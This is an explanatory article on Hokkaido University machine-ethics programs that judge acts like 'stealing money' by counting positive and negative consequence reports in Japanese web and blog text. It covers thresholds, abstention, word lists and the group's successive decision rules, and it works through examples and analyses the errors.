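# Judging acts by counting cases: majority thresholds and abstention in machine ethics

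## What it means to judge an act by counting cases

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave acceptably toward people, and perhaps toward other machines, which is roughly how Anderson and Anderson (2007) defined it in *Machine Ethics* when the field was new. It deals with the conduct of the machine itself, whereas most of the ethics of technology deals with what people do with machines. Work in the field ranges from philosophical essays to working programs. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attempts to build such programs, covers 49 papers describing 48 machines. Some of these machines choose what to do next, while others only assess an act that someone enters, such as stealing a car.

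A program can assess an act by collecting many descriptions of it, marking each as favourable or unfavourable, and calculating each side's share. If one side has a large enough majority, the program adopts that side's verdict. Otherwise, it calls the act ambiguous or gives no verdict. Rafal Rzepka, Kenji Araki and their colleagues at Hokkaido University in Japan built the best-documented systems of this kind, which searched Japanese web pages for what happened to people after they did something.

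The usual alternative to counting cases is the top-down approach, in which the designer programs in a moral theory or a set of duties and the program derives its verdict from them. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a 2024 literature review, finds that much of the early work took this approach. Suppose the rule is that taking another person's property without consent is wrong. The program then only has to establish whether an act falls under the rule, and the number of bloggers who say they enjoyed a stolen bicycle doesn't affect the verdict. A program that counts cases takes a bottom-up approach, which starts from data. It has no premise about property, so its verdict on stealing depends on the texts it has found and would change if the texts did. Rules make a system predictable, but as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, every exception means amending the rule, which ends up extremely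 long. A counting system can judge any act that people have written enough about, but it inherits any gaps and biases in what they wrote.

Counting cases differs less from applying programmed moral rules than it seems to, because designing the method still involves moral decisions. In *Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment*, Rzepka and Araki (2012) describe their method as one that requires no programming of any moral rule. This is true in that nobody typed in "stealing is wrong", but somebody did decide which words mark a good or a bad outcome and how large a majority has to be.

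### Cases, shares and thresholds

Take an invented act: telling a friend that her business plan will fail. Suppose a search turns up twenty usable reports from people who did this. In one the friend said thank you a year later; in another she stopped answering the phone. Each report is a *case*, meaning one recorded instance that bears on the act. The *polarity* of a case is its mark as positive or negative. Here fourteen cases are positive and six negative, so the *positive share*, which is the positive cases divided by the positive and negative cases together, is

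s = P / (P + N) = 14 / (14 + 6) = 70%.

A report with no mark either way (the friend shrugged) stays out of the sum.

The designer turns the share into a verdict by setting a *threshold*, the share that a side must reach for the system to give that side's verdict. With a threshold of two-thirds, 70% is enough and the output is "good". With a threshold of 80%, the same twenty reports produce "ambiguous". If the negative side has to meet the same threshold, "bad" requires a positive share of at most one-third under the two-thirds threshold and at most 20% under the 80% threshold. The range between the limits for "bad" and "good" is the *ambiguity band*. With twenty cases, it runs from 7 to 13 positive cases under the two-thirds threshold and from 5 to 15 under the 80% threshold. Even under the two-thirds threshold, the verdict on the business plan would change to "ambiguous" if one positive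 report had been negative, because the share would fall to 65%.

*Abstention* means giving neither "good" nor "bad" as a judgement. A system may abstain because the cases are evenly split, such as ten against ten, or because it found too few to judge by, such as two. What a robot does after abstaining is a separate decision. Rzepka and Araki (2014), in *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self*, describe a program that gives a judgement when more than two-thirds of people agree and otherwise avoids the act. Avoiding the act is also a choice with moral weight, because someone may have needed the help it would have given.

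*Coverage* is the fraction of acts on which the system gives a verdict of good or bad. A system that gives thirty verdicts on fifty acts has a coverage of 60%. For a fixed collection of cases, raising the threshold widens the ambiguity band, so coverage can fall or stay the same but cannot rise. Coverage also matters when interpreting accuracy, because a system can achieve high accuracy by giving verdicts only on easy acts.

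### Consequences and verdicts

In the example, the program counted what happened after the act. It could instead have collected people's verdicts, such as "you owe a friend the truth" and "it was cruel of him to say it". Rzepka and Araki (2015), in *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners*, call such verdicts direct evaluation. They call it indirect evaluation when the program draws its judgment from consequences, such as a criminal sentence.

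Counting people's opinions of an act and counting its consequences involve the same arithmetic but support different inferences. If most people call an act wrong and the system outputs "bad", it is reporting their opinion. To get the same output from consequences, one must also assume that bad things tend to follow bad acts and good things good ones. *Machine Moral Development* (Komuda, Ptaszynski and colleagues, 2010) points out that this assumption fails for assassins, who earn money for killing, and for accident victims, who suffer without having done anything wrong. Reports of consequences also depend on who writes them. A cheat whom nobody caught can truthfully report a good year, and the person he cheated may never connect the loss with him. However, people also judge acts they have never encountered and may only be repeating a convention, while a report of consequences at least claims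 that something happened.

The Hokkaido systems rely mainly on consequences, but they don't fully separate consequences from moral verdicts. Their word lists include terms for "unforgivable" and for reprimands, and a writer who calls an act unforgivable has already judged it. Other projects used verdicts directly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, a 2026 paper, gives Delphi as its example of the bottom-up approach. Delphi draws on 1.7 million annotations to predict whether people would find an act good or bad.

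### The 2005 proposal

Rzepka and Araki first presented the idea to the field at a 2005 symposium, where computer scientists and philosophers met to clarify what machine ethics was (Anderson and Anderson, 2007, *The status of machine ethics*). Their paper, *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?* (2005), grew out of their work on conversation programs. They had been trying to compute the average personality of Japanese internet users, a "Mr. Internet" who wore jeans if most users did and liked beer because most Japanese did. This was much harder than they had expected, so they looked for other uses for the statistics, such as making housework robots safe. General principles gave little guidance for housework. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics tell a robot not to harm people, but the robot would first have to know what harms whom, and in which situations. Rzepka and Araki therefore proposed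 that the machine look up what people commonly report as the results of an action and how they feel about those results.

The simplest part of the design was an opinion check that they called Positiveness. It counts how often a thing appears with words of liking and disliking, and gives the strong words a weight of 1.3. As printed, the formula is

Positiveness = (disliked + 1.3 × hated) / (liked + 1.3 × loved).

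The fraction is presumably upside down, since the text treats a low value as bad. In the paper's example, most Japanese people like beer, but negative opinions dominate when the query is "warm beer". The result is a ratio between favourable and unfavourable mentions, which can easily be converted into a share. Two favourable mentions for every unfavourable one, for instance, make a favourable share of two-thirds.

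Rzepka and Araki defend the approach by analogy with grammar. People learn to speak without studying grammar, and most people behave ethically without studying ethics, so a robot might do well to choose as most people in its culture choose. They also ask whether it would be safer to have machines "imitating millions not few", where the few are the people who would otherwise write the general rules, but they say it is too early to answer. By 2015 they were arguing more firmly that counting avoids dependence on a single ethical theory or a small group's rules, and spares designers the endless job of writing a rule for every possible situation.

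They admitted from the start that the majority may not always be correct, but said they would keep that hypothesis as long as it worked. Their example of a majority error is the height of Mount Everest, since few people know the latest satellite measurement. They believe such errors are harmless because they do not affect everyday life. This reasoning seems too easy, because a majority that approves of some cruelty does affect everyday life, and a household robot that copied it would be acting on the mistake. In their 2014 paper, Rzepka and Araki ask whether most of us are really correct and whether what most of us do is really safe.

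The subtitle of the 2005 paper calls common sense a "safety valve". While the owner is at home, the robot can propose an action and leave the decision to the owner. When it is alone, or alone with small children, it has to decide for itself, and knowledge of what people usually do should hold it back. Rzepka and Araki planned to test this in a simulated flat, with fires and intruders, but the paper reports no results. They also raised a problem with their approach. Most people who meet an intruder may get scared and do nothing, and a robot that does the same may not be useful. They expected their robot to call the emergency number. As a second safeguard, a program could ignore any option that too few people discuss. They found about 40.9 times more information on the web about what to do with a cut finger than about what to do when one rules the world. This cut-off depends on the amount of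 text, regardless of the positive share.

### Bentham, Kohlberg and the crowd

The group drew on three sources. The first is the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who set out a procedure for measuring the tendency of an act in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). For each person affected, one adds up the pleasures and subtracts the pains, weighing each by factors such as intensity, duration and certainty, and then sums the results for everyone. Bentham did not expect people to follow this procedure before every moral judgement, but he thought that the more closely they followed it, the more exact their judgement would be.

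A plain count of cases ignores how much each case matters. Six ruined friendships might well outweigh fourteen polite thank-yous in Bentham's sum, but the positive share treats all twenty cases alike. The group already knew this in 2009, when Rzepka, Masui and Araki planned, in *The First Challenge to Discover Morality Level In Text Utterances*, to count the immoral consequences of an act and then use Bentham's calculus to grade how bad the act was.

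The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that moral reasoning develops through six stages. People start with avoiding punishment and self-interest, move on to the approval of others and law and order, and may finally reach ideas of a social contract and universal principles. The Hokkaido group turned these stages into a list of social consequences to search for, such as praise and reprimand, award and penalty, and legal and illegal.

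This takes little from Kohlberg, who classified people by their reasoning. Crain (1985) stresses in *Theories of Development* that Kohlberg was mainly concerned with the reasons behind an answer. A list of rewards and punishments contains no reasons. A program that rates how wrong an act is by its punishment is closest to Kohlberg's lowest stage, and Komuda and colleagues themselves describe what can go wrong there. If parents punish a child for one day when he kills his hamster but for seven when he spoils his dinner with sweets, he will conclude that the sweets were worse.

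The last borrowing is the "wisdom of crowds", the claim that many people together can judge better than a few, which James Surowiecki popularised in his 2004 book of that name. Komuda and colleagues adapted it to the opinions and comments that people leave online and called it the "Wisdom of Web-Crowd". This is the most important of the borrowings, because it is the reason to think that a majority of cases is worth following at all. Rzepka and Araki note Surowiecki's warning that groups are not always smarter than individuals, for instance when their members work together or are influenced by a charismatic person. They also grant that the average opinion of bloggers may not represent the whole society. Bloggers also read blogs, so twenty posts are not necessarily twenty separate judgements.

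Counting cases gives only a description of what people think, even if the crowd is well behaved. A positive share of 70% means that seven in ten of the marked reports were favourable, but it does not follow that one ought to tell the friend about her business plan. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, a 2026 paper, repeats the argument that a purely bottom-up machine ethics makes this leap from "is" to "ought". Testing the system does not remove the difficulty, because its answers are again compared with people's opinions. For their 2012 experiments, Rzepka and Araki asked seven Japanese people, aged 22 to 29, to rate the acts. Tolmeijer and colleagues compare this with image recognition, where there is a fact about whether the picture shows a giraffe; in ethics, the existence of such facts is disputed. A program that matches the seven raters has predicted their opinions, which may be enough for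 a vacuum cleaner, but the match does not show that the raters were right.

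## Collecting cases and marking them positive or negative

Before the Hokkaido program can count cases, it has to find them and classify each one as positive or negative without human help. Rzepka, Araki and their colleagues rebuilt this part of the system several times between 2009 and 2015. The worked example here is the phrase "stealing money" (*okane wo nusumu*), which Komuda and colleagues used in 2010.

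### From a phrase to a search

Japanese writing has no spaces between words, so the program first uses MeCab, a standard tool, to split the phrase into words and label their parts of speech. This produces a noun (*okane*, money), a particle that marks it as the object (*wo*) and a verb (*nusumu*, to steal). A search for the bare phrase would bring up film plots and police statistics, so the program puts the verb into forms that introduce the action's consequences. The 2010 version used five: *nusumu-to* (roughly "if one steals"), *nusumu-node* and *nusumu-kara* ("because one steals"), *nusun-de* ("steals, and then") and *nusun-dara* ("once one has stolen"). An earlier version, which Rzepka and colleagues presented in 2009, used only *-node* and *-to*.

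Each form becomes an exact-match query, which finds only text containing the whole string. This helps with phrases such as "killing time", an example Rzepka and Araki gave in 2014. A simple keyword program would class it as dangerous because of the word "killing", whereas a search for what follows the whole phrase should turn up nothing alarming. However, long inputs rarely match anything. A search for "stealing money from a friend's coat at a party" is far less likely to find a match than a search for "stealing money".

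The 2010 version sent its queries to the search engine Yahoo Japan and collected snippets, the short extracts displayed with each result. Komuda and colleagues give the limit as 100 snippets per verb form in one place and 500 in another; later papers give 500, or 2,500 per act. The program got the right answer for "stealing money", although it extracted only nine emotion words from all the snippets. The paper is inconsistent about whether three of these were anger and two sadness or the reverse, but with one word for fear, at least six of the nine were unpleasant. A separate search for social consequences ranked penalties and reprimands highest.

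### From the web to a blog archive

Yahoo allowed only 5,000 searches a day, and the program was too slow for the group to use it in conversation, as they wanted. They therefore moved to a stored collection of posts from the Japanese blog service Ameba, with about 5.5 billion words in 274 million sentences. Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013) report that in the first attempt, which used the old verb forms, the program found consequences for only 6 of their 69 test acts. They counted the hits for eleven Japanese forms. "Stealing something" got at most four hits for any form, while "drinking alcohol" got as many as 406. Bloggers write much more about drinking than about their thefts, so the amount of evidence depends on what people like to write about and has little to do with how serious the act is.

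The group first tried to fix this by dropping the conditional and causal forms. They searched for the plain verb, and then for its stem, cutting *taberu* (to eat) to *tabe* to match more tenses. Using stems doubled the number of acts for which the program found something. But without "if" or "because", the search was no longer specific to consequences. It would match "I hate people who steal money", a direct evaluation, as readily as a report of what happened to a thief.

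In 2015 Rzepka and Araki brought back the conditional forms because the looser search had produced more explicit errors, where the program's verdict was the opposite of the human one. They now used fifteen forms, including past tenses, and the search program Apache Solr, which returned up to 100 snippets for each form. A search for "stealing money" could therefore return at most 1,500 snippets.

The program then cleaned the text. Japanese bloggers often end a sentence with an emoticon, so the program replaced emoticons with full stops. It discarded sentences with explanations in brackets, and sentences shorter than 30 bytes or longer than 250, limits that Rzepka and Araki set by experiment. (A Japanese character usually takes two or three bytes, so the shortest sentences it kept had ten to fifteen characters.) Another tool, ASA, divided the remaining sentences into meaningful chunks, and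 the program searched these for words from its lists.

Rzepka and Araki also had to choose how much text around the act the program should search. A blogger may confess to a theft in one sentence and describe being caught in the next, so they tried including the sentences before and after the match. They kept only the following sentences, which gave the most correct and partly correct verdicts on their largest set of acts. The preceding sentences did better than they had expected, which gave them the idea of using those sentences to find out why people acted. They had pointed out in 2014 that stealing a car to help someone is not the same as stealing it for fun. The 2015 count does not use such reasons, so a theft to pay for medicine counts the same as a theft to pay for drinks.

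### The two word lists

The program marks polarity with two lists of words, which the group calls lexicons. One covers feelings and the other covers society's responses to an act.

The list of emotional expressions comes from a dictionary by Akira Nakamura, who spent decades collecting them from Japanese literature and sorted them into ten categories. In the 2010 version, the largest category was dislike, with 532 entries, followed by excitement (269), gloom (232), joy (224), anger (199), fondness (197), fear (147), surprise (129), relief (106) and shame (65). Besides single words like *ureshii* (happy), the list has idioms and similes, such as one for sadness that hurts like physical pain. The group chose it because they were working within one culture and wanted a classification made for Japanese.

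The dictionary was drawn from novels, so it was not an obvious fit for blogs. By 2012 the group was using 1,677 of its expressions, and Rzepka and Araki cut these to the 145 most frequent, removing old and rare ones. Together with stemming the verbs, this reduced the average time per act from about 40 seconds to 7. It also made the verdicts more accurate, because the outdated expressions had produced extra matches but mostly added noise.

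The categories are not evenly balanced between good and bad. In the 2010 list, dislike alone has more entries than joy, fondness and relief combined (532 against 527). An even split of matches is therefore not a natural neutral point, although this doesn't prove that the count leans towards "bad", because one common word for happiness may appear more often than a hundred rare ones for disgust. Excitement and surprise are even harder to classify as good or bad. For the input "has killed mother", Komuda and colleagues counted shock together with dislike and anger and reported that 59% of the emotions showed disapproval. Treating shock as disapproval seems fair for a murder, but people are also surprised by good things, such as presents.

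The emotional list also doesn't show whose feelings the program has found. Komuda and colleagues knew that an act looks different to the person who does it, the person it is done to and a spectator. When they entered "to fire somebody", the most common emotion was fear, with 7 of 40 matches, just ahead of joy and excitement. For "to be fired", it was sadness, with 6 of 25. Rewording the input therefore changes the result, but the program still adds together the feelings of everyone in the text for any one wording. With "stealing money", the anger is presumably the victim's, while the fear could be the thief's.

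The second list is the one adapted from Kohlberg's stages. Rzepka and Araki gave it ten categories so that it would be comparable with Nakamura's. These form five opposed pairs:

| Pair | Positive entries | Negative entries |
|---|---|---|
| Award or penalty | 25 | 15 |
| Praise or reprimand | 18 | 33 |
| Legal or illegal | 8 | 8 |
| Approval or disapproval by society | 8 | 8 |
| Forgivable or unforgivable | 6 | 5 |

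The list has 65 positive entries and 69 negative ones. Most of the words came from Japanese thesauri, so the awards category is full of synonyms for prizes, and the penalties category has terms for fines and imprisonment. The list is less varied than its size suggests, because it includes different spellings, tenses and stems of the same word. "Praise", for instance, appears as *homeru*, *hometa*, *homerare* and other forms. The stem *homerare* matches several forms of "was praised", but it also matches *homerarenakatta*, "was not praised", because Japanese puts the negation at the end of the verb.

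The list moved away from Kohlberg as the group improved it. For the 2015 version, Rzepka and Araki removed some Chinese characters that had caused false matches and added phrases by trial and error. The two lists then had 258 keywords in total. One added phrase was "being killed", which they preferred to "being executed" because it occurs more often. An execution is a punishment, but being killed is, as they put it, just a very bad outcome, and it can happen to a soldier, a pedestrian or the victim of the act being judged. The phrase improved the program's overall performance, but a match no longer shows that anyone responded to the act as wrong. Matches can again include the accidental victims that Komuda and colleagues had warned about in 2010.

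Keeping both lists still made sense. In the 2012 tests, verdicts based on social consequences correlated with those based on emotions, and when one list yielded nothing, the other very often yielded something.

### Three restrictions on what counts

The earlier versions accepted a listed word wherever it appeared in the snippet. In 2015 Rzepka and Araki added three restrictions, each meant to prevent a particular mistake.

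The first restriction is that the word must come after the verb. Their example is the input "to marry a nice girl" and a sentence about a man who was unhappy for a long time until he married a nice girl and his life improved. Without the restriction, "unhappy" would count against the marriage, although the marriage ended the unhappiness. The restriction suits Japanese, where the clause with "if" or "because" normally comes before the main clause, so the result follows the act in the text as well as in time.

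The second restriction deals with negation. If the chunk that contains the listed word also contains a negation, the program ignores the word, so "don't like" doesn't count as "like" and "was not praised" doesn't count as praise. In 2013 Komuda and colleagues had tried a cruder version that threw out every sentence containing a negation, and the number of correct verdicts fell significantly. The cruder version loses good evidence such as "I stole money, couldn't sleep, and felt ashamed" because the sentence contains "couldn't". The later version keeps it because the chunk with "ashamed" has no negation.

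Even the narrower version throws away information. It drops "he stole money and was not arrested", a true report of what followed a theft, but keeps "he stole money and was arrested". The program will therefore tend to overstate how regularly the bloggers say theft leads to arrest. This bias happens to favour the verdict most people would want for theft. But it also makes acts that people expect to be rewarded, such as helping a stranger, look better rewarded than they are, because cases where the helper got no thanks drop out. The category of unforgivable acts includes phrases like "shall never be forgiven", which themselves contain a negation, so the restriction, taken literally, would discard them too.

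The third restriction removes exact duplicates within a blog, so a sentence that a blogger repeats counts only once. But the sentence counts again if someone else copies it, which affects how much weight a majority deserves.

All three restrictions make the evidence cleaner but leave less of it. They also don't change what the program counts, which is matches with its lists, so one sentence can be counted several times. Suppose it finds two reports of an act, one with a single positive word and one with two negative words. The positive share is 50% if it counts reports, but 33% if it counts words. If a case is one person's report, counting words counts the second blogger twice.

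### Where the polarity went wrong

This double counting contributed to one of the explicit errors that Rzepka and Araki analysed in 2015. The input was "preventing a war", and the program's verdict was the opposite of the human raters'. The program had found few examples, and one was a sentence to the effect that telling our children "war is a misery" and "war is a tragedy" is not enough to prevent wars. "Misery" and "tragedy" counted as two negative matches and turned the verdict negative, although both words described war, which the writer wanted to prevent.

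None of the three restrictions would have caught this sentence, because the two words come after the verb, the negation belongs to "enough", and nothing is repeated. Rzepka and Araki suggest ignoring sentences with quotations for now. They also found fault with the verb form *tame*, which can mean "because of" or "in order to". Here it meant "in order to", so what followed was advice on how to prevent wars rather than an account of what preventing one had led to. Adding verb forms brings in more text, but some forms bring in the wrong kind, and Rzepka and Araki concluded that they might have to test the forms one by one.

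The other explicit error concerned "preventing conception". Most of the bloggers who described consequences were writing about how their pets had reacted. The program counted these as evidence about people because it did not check who had done what to whom. The 2009 design did make a rough check of whether the actor was a human, an animal or a thing, by searching the web for phrases such as "X has lied" and "to keep X". It was right about 60% of the time for humans and 90% for animals. In 2015 Rzepka and Araki hoped to use ASA to identify the actor and the one acted upon, though its output was still noisy. They also thought that sorting them into humans, animals and objects would be too simple, since a person's mother matters to him in a way that a stranger does not.

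Rzepka and Araki attributed both errors largely to a shortage of example sentences. In their 2014 paper they had argued more generally that errors in analysing sentences matter less when a program has millions of sentences. This is plausible for "preventing a war", where one unrepresentative sentence decided the result and a few dozen ordinary ones would have outvoted it. It is much less plausible for the pets, because those errors all pointed the same way, and extra data only cancels errors that point in different directions. If most people who write about the subject online are pet owners, a larger archive will contain more pet owners, and the program will be wrong with greater confidence.

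Searches can also pick up text about fictional acts instead of real ones. In 2010, Komuda and colleagues found only five emotion words for "killing 3 people", including two for anger and one for joy. They guessed that the joy might have come from a game review, where shooting three enemies is better than shooting two. Whether or not they were right, that one word made up a fifth of the evidence. "Someone has killed a man" produced 97 matches, 32 of them for fear, which was well ahead of any other emotion.

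In 2015, Rzepka and Araki were not very worried about fiction, arguing that even when bloggers invent worlds, they describe punishments for evil deeds and feel for the characters, including aliens and dragons. This is a reasonable defence of novels and most films, where murder is usually still treated as wrong. It doesn't help with games in which killing is the goal, which Rzepka and Araki mention themselves, because the player's pleasure is a positive emotion and an ordinary killing should be marked negative.

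Other results from 2010 are strange and have no obvious explanation. For "deceiving somebody", joy slightly outnumbered fear (12 matches to 10, out of 37), and the main social consequence was "forgiven". That version of the program did not account for negation, so some bloggers may have written that they could *not* forgive it, but the paper gives no examples to check. The same romanised phrase, *hito ni damasareru*, appears twice in the results, once translated as "being deceived", where joy leads with 25 of 61 matches, and once as "being tricked", where sadness leads with 10 of 21. The Japanese originals may have differed in spelling. If spelling alone changed the leading emotion from joy to sadness, the program was measuring something other than how it feels to be deceived.

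"Killing a president" failed for the opposite reason. The program found sentences containing the phrase, but none had a word from either list, so P and N were both zero and there was no share to calculate. Most people would find this act easier to judge than "driving a car", but hardly anyone can write about it from experience, and people who discuss an assassination may not use any of the 258 keywords. Rzepka and Araki suggest searching for synonyms of "president", or searching again with phrases from the sentences already found. The second idea could reach more text, but each step away from the original phrase makes it easier to collect sentences about something else.

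### Extending the method beyond Japanese

Rzepka and Araki (2017), in *What People Say?*, described their approach as web-based casuistry. Casuistry is the practice of judging a new moral problem by comparing it with particular cases, and the name fits because the program starts from reports of what people did. In *2017 Fiscal Year Research-status Report*, a progress report on a research grant, Rzepka lists the paper among his tests of various parameters and gives moral judgement as the parameter it dealt with.

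According to the grant report, Rzepka had obtained two large Japanese web collections, which tripled the amount of Japanese text, along with collections in English, Chinese, German, Spanish and Polish. He had also prepared or obtained lists of positive and negative words for these languages, and had lists for Russian and Korean but no text to use them on. This work took so long that other parts of the project fell behind. His next step was to prepare, for each language, the linguistic clues that connect a cause with its effect.

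Rzepka, Li and Araki then extended the system, which had worked only in Japanese, and ran preliminary tests in English and Chinese (*First Trials with Culture-Dependent Moral Commonsense Acquisition*, 2018). They wanted to explore whether a machine could acquire universal ethical rules, and they ended by inviting discussion of which values, such as tolerance, a machine with human-level intelligence should adopt.

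Extending the method to English takes more than translating the word lists, because the 2015 restrictions depend on Japanese grammar. English sentences can naturally state a consequence before or after the act, so a program that looked only after the verb would miss the consequence in "you'll go to prison if you steal money". An English version needs a different way to tell a consequence from what happened before the act.

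The reason for adding languages comes from the 2014 paper, in which Rzepka and Araki proposed comparing several languages as a check on any one crowd. They acknowledged that many people regarded Osama bin Laden as a hero while others wanted him killed. A program that found such a split between two languages could report two verdicts. If it pooled the texts instead, the language with more texts would have more influence on the verdict.

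## Turning counts into a verdict

After the search, the program uses a decision rule to turn the positive and negative matches with its word lists into a verdict. The Hokkaido group published a ratio in 2005, a rule that ranks categories in 2013 and a rule based on the share of positive matches in 2015. These rules can give different verdicts on the same matches.

### The 2005 ratio

Inverting the printed Positiveness fraction, so that likes are in the numerator, makes a high value mean approval. Rzepka and Araki sorted reactions into five levels (negative, slightly negative, neutral, slightly positive and positive) but didn't give the cutoffs between them. The 2005 formula therefore measures opinion but still needs a threshold.

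A ratio R corresponds to a positive share of R / (1 + R), so a ratio of 1.5 is 60% and a ratio of 4 is 80%. The share is easier to work with because the ratio is undefined when nobody dislikes the thing, while the share is 100%.

The weight of 1.3 for "loved" and "hated" makes little difference, even when one side uses only strong words and the other only mild ones, which is where it matters most. If ten people love something and ten dislike it, the weighted ratio is 13 to 10 and the positive share rises from 50% to 56.5%, which would still be ambiguous with a threshold of 60%. To reach two-thirds, the side with the strong words needs about 61% of the unweighted mentions.

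### The 2013 rule

Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013) based the verdict on categories such as joy, fear or penalties, of which each word list has ten. Their rule works as follows:

1. Rank the categories by their number of matches and take the top three.
2. If the largest has more than 50% of the matches, keep only that one.
3. If it doesn't, but the two largest together have more than 50%, keep those two.
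4. Otherwise, keep all three.
5. If two-thirds of the remaining categories are positive, the verdict is "good". If two-thirds are negative, it is "bad". If neither side dominates, it is "ambiguous".
6. If there are fewer than three matches in total, record a retrieval failure.

The 2010 results for "flowers bloom" are the simplest case for the rule. Joy had 56 of the 87 matches, or 64%, so the program would keep only joy and call the act "good". This is an odd moral verdict. Rzepka and colleagues had written in 2009 that they still needed to find the borderline between acts that involve ethics and acts that don't, but the 2013 rule has no separate output for acts that don't involve ethics.

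Komuda and colleagues' prose description of the rule requires "2/3" of the categories for a verdict, but their flowchart requires more than two-thirds. Since the program keeps at most three categories, more than two-thirds means all of them. If two categories are positive and one is negative, the verdict is "good" under the prose version and "ambiguous" under the flowchart.

The versions also differ on what the 50% is a percentage of. In the prose, it appears to be the combined matches of the top three categories, while in the flowchart it is all the matches. If the prose is right, the program can never keep three categories. The third category is no larger than the other two, so the top two always have at least two-thirds of the combined matches, and step 3 always applies if step 2 doesn't. With only one or two categories left, the positive fraction is zero, a half or one, so it doesn't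 matter whether the threshold is two-thirds or more than two-thirds. The flowchart's percentage fits the rest of the rule better, because it allows the program to keep a third category.

### The 2015 rule

In 2015 Rzepka and Araki dropped the ranking. The program adds up the positive and negative matches and calculates the positive share. It labels the act good if the share is above 66.6%, bad if it is below 33.3%, and ambiguous if it is in between.

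Rzepka and Araki describe this approach as one-third positive, one-third ambiguous and one-third negative. It divides the range of possible shares into equal parts, but that doesn't show that a two-thirds majority is strong enough. They also tried four other pairs of thresholds (49% and 51%, 40% and 60%, 30% and 70%, 20% and 80%), and 40% and 60% gave the best agreement with the human raters.

The 2015 rule has no stated minimum number of matches. For "being killed by a robot", the 2010 program found one match for fear and one for sadness. The 2013 rule would treat this as a retrieval failure because two matches are too few, while the 2015 rule would calculate a positive share of 0% and return the verdict "bad".

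Rounding the thresholds also causes a small problem. The 2010 table for "deceiving a friend" lists six matches for joy and three for fear. The positive share is 66.67%, which is above 66.6%, but the negative share is 33.33%, which is not below 33.3%. The program therefore classes deceiving a friend as good if it checks only the majority, but as ambiguous if it also checks the minority. This can only happen when the number of matches is a multiple of three, which is not rare in small samples.

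### Two worked examples

The 2010 tables contain enough numbers to compare the rules, although Komuda and colleagues used them only to rank emotions. The tables list only the leading emotions for each act, so the shares below are calculated from the listed matches. This section counts fear, anger and sadness as negative, and joy and relief as positive. It also assumes that excitement is positive, although the category's Japanese name, *takaburi*, can also mean agitation.

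For "to fire somebody", the program found 40 matches, of which the table lists 28: fear 7, joy 6, excitement 6, relief 5 and anger 4. Joy, excitement and relief are positive and make up 17 of the 28 listed matches, or 60.7%. Firing somebody would therefore be judged good with a threshold of 60% but ambiguous with a threshold of two-thirds.

The 2013 rule starts from the ranking. Fear accounts for 17.5% of the 40 matches, and fear and joy together account for 32.5%, so the program keeps fear, joy and excitement. Two of these three emotions are positive, so the act is good if two-thirds is enough and ambiguous if it isn't.

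"Someone has killed a man" had 97 matches, of which the table lists 63: fear 32, excitement 16 and sadness 15. Fear and sadness make 47 negative matches, or 75% of those listed, so the act is bad with a two-thirds threshold but would be ambiguous with an 80% threshold. Under the 2013 rule, the program keeps all three categories because fear has 33% of all the matches, and fear and excitement together have 48 of 97, just under half. Fear and sadness are negative but excitement is not, so two of the three categories are negative. This meets the "2/3" in the prose but not the "more than 2/3" in the flowchart, so the flowchart rule classes the killing as ambiguous.

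If the 50% means half the matches in the top three categories, as in the prose, fear has 32 of 63 matches, or 50.8%. Fear alone then determines the verdict, and the act is bad. For the firing, the same reading leaves fear and joy, one negative and one positive, so the verdict is "ambiguous".

| Rule | To fire somebody | Someone has killed a man |
|---|---|---|
| 2013: 50% of the top three categories' matches | ambiguous | bad |
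| 2013: 50% of all matches, verdict at two-thirds | good | bad |
| 2013: 50% of all matches, verdict above two-thirds | ambiguous | ambiguous |
| 2015: thresholds of 40% and 60% | good | bad |
| 2015: thresholds of 33.3% and 66.6% | ambiguous | bad |
| 2015: thresholds of 20% and 80% | ambiguous | ambiguous |

The missing matches could change some of the results for the 2015 rule. If the table for the firing lists emotions in order of frequency, none of the five it omits can have more than four matches. Of these five, only fondness is clearly positive, and surprise could be positive or negative. The positive share of all 40 matches is then between 42.5% and 62.5%. With a two-thirds threshold, the verdict is "ambiguous" whatever the missing matches are, but at 60% it could be "good", only if fondness and surprise have four matches each and surprise counts as positive. For the killing, the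 positive share of all 97 matches could be from 16.5% to 51.5%, so the act could be bad or ambiguous at two-thirds, but not good.

Whether excitement counts as positive or negative affects the results for these acts more than any change in the threshold between 60% and two-thirds. If it counts as negative, the positive share for firing somebody falls from 60.7% to 39.3%, and with thresholds of 40% and 60% the verdict changes from "good" to "bad". If the program ignores excitement, the listed matches split 11 to 11. "Killing a criminal", with joy 8, excitement 8 and fear 7, has a positive share of 70% when excitement is positive and 35% when it is negative.

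### What to count

The 2013 rule applies its two-thirds threshold to categories, while the 2015 rule applies it to mentions. For "telling a lie", the leading emotions were joy with 12 matches, dislike with 11 and sadness with 10, out of 61. Two of these three categories are negative, so lying can count as bad under the 2013 rule. The mentions in these categories are 36% positive and 64% negative, so neither share reaches two-thirds and the result is ambiguous under the 2015 rule.

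Counting categories can also reverse the majority. Suppose a program finds 100 matches: 15 each for joy, fondness and relief, and 11 each for fear, anger, sadness, dislike and shame. The top three categories are all positive, so the 2013 rule produces "good" even if it requires more than two-thirds. Yet 55 of the 100 matches are negative. The negative categories rank lower because Nakamura's dictionary divides unpleasant feelings into more categories than pleasant ones, which leaves fewer matches in each. A designer who merged dislike and anger would get a different verdict from the same blogs. This seems a good reason to prefer the 2015 rule, which gives the same share however the designer divides the negative words.

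Counting mentions still gives more weight to whoever writes the most. In 2014 Rzepka and Araki described the two-thirds majority as one of users, but their program counted what it found in the text. If a manager writes six cheerful posts about firing people and three other bloggers write one fearful post each, six of the nine posts are positive, but three of the four authors are negative. To count authors, the program would need a record of who wrote each post and a rule for people whose own posts disagree.

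The program also needs a rule for combining the results from the two word lists. For "having sex", the 2010 program found 17 matches for joy and 16 for fondness out of 41, which points clearly to "good", but the most common social consequence was a penalty. Komuda and colleagues based the 2013 verdict on the top three categories of both lists, but did not make clear whether the lists were ranked together or separately. The 2015 program adds the matches from both lists together, so the list with more matches has more influence. A designer could instead get a separate verdict from each list and call the act ambiguous if they conflict. This would be more cautious, but the second list could no longer be used to settle close cases.

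### How much each mention weighs

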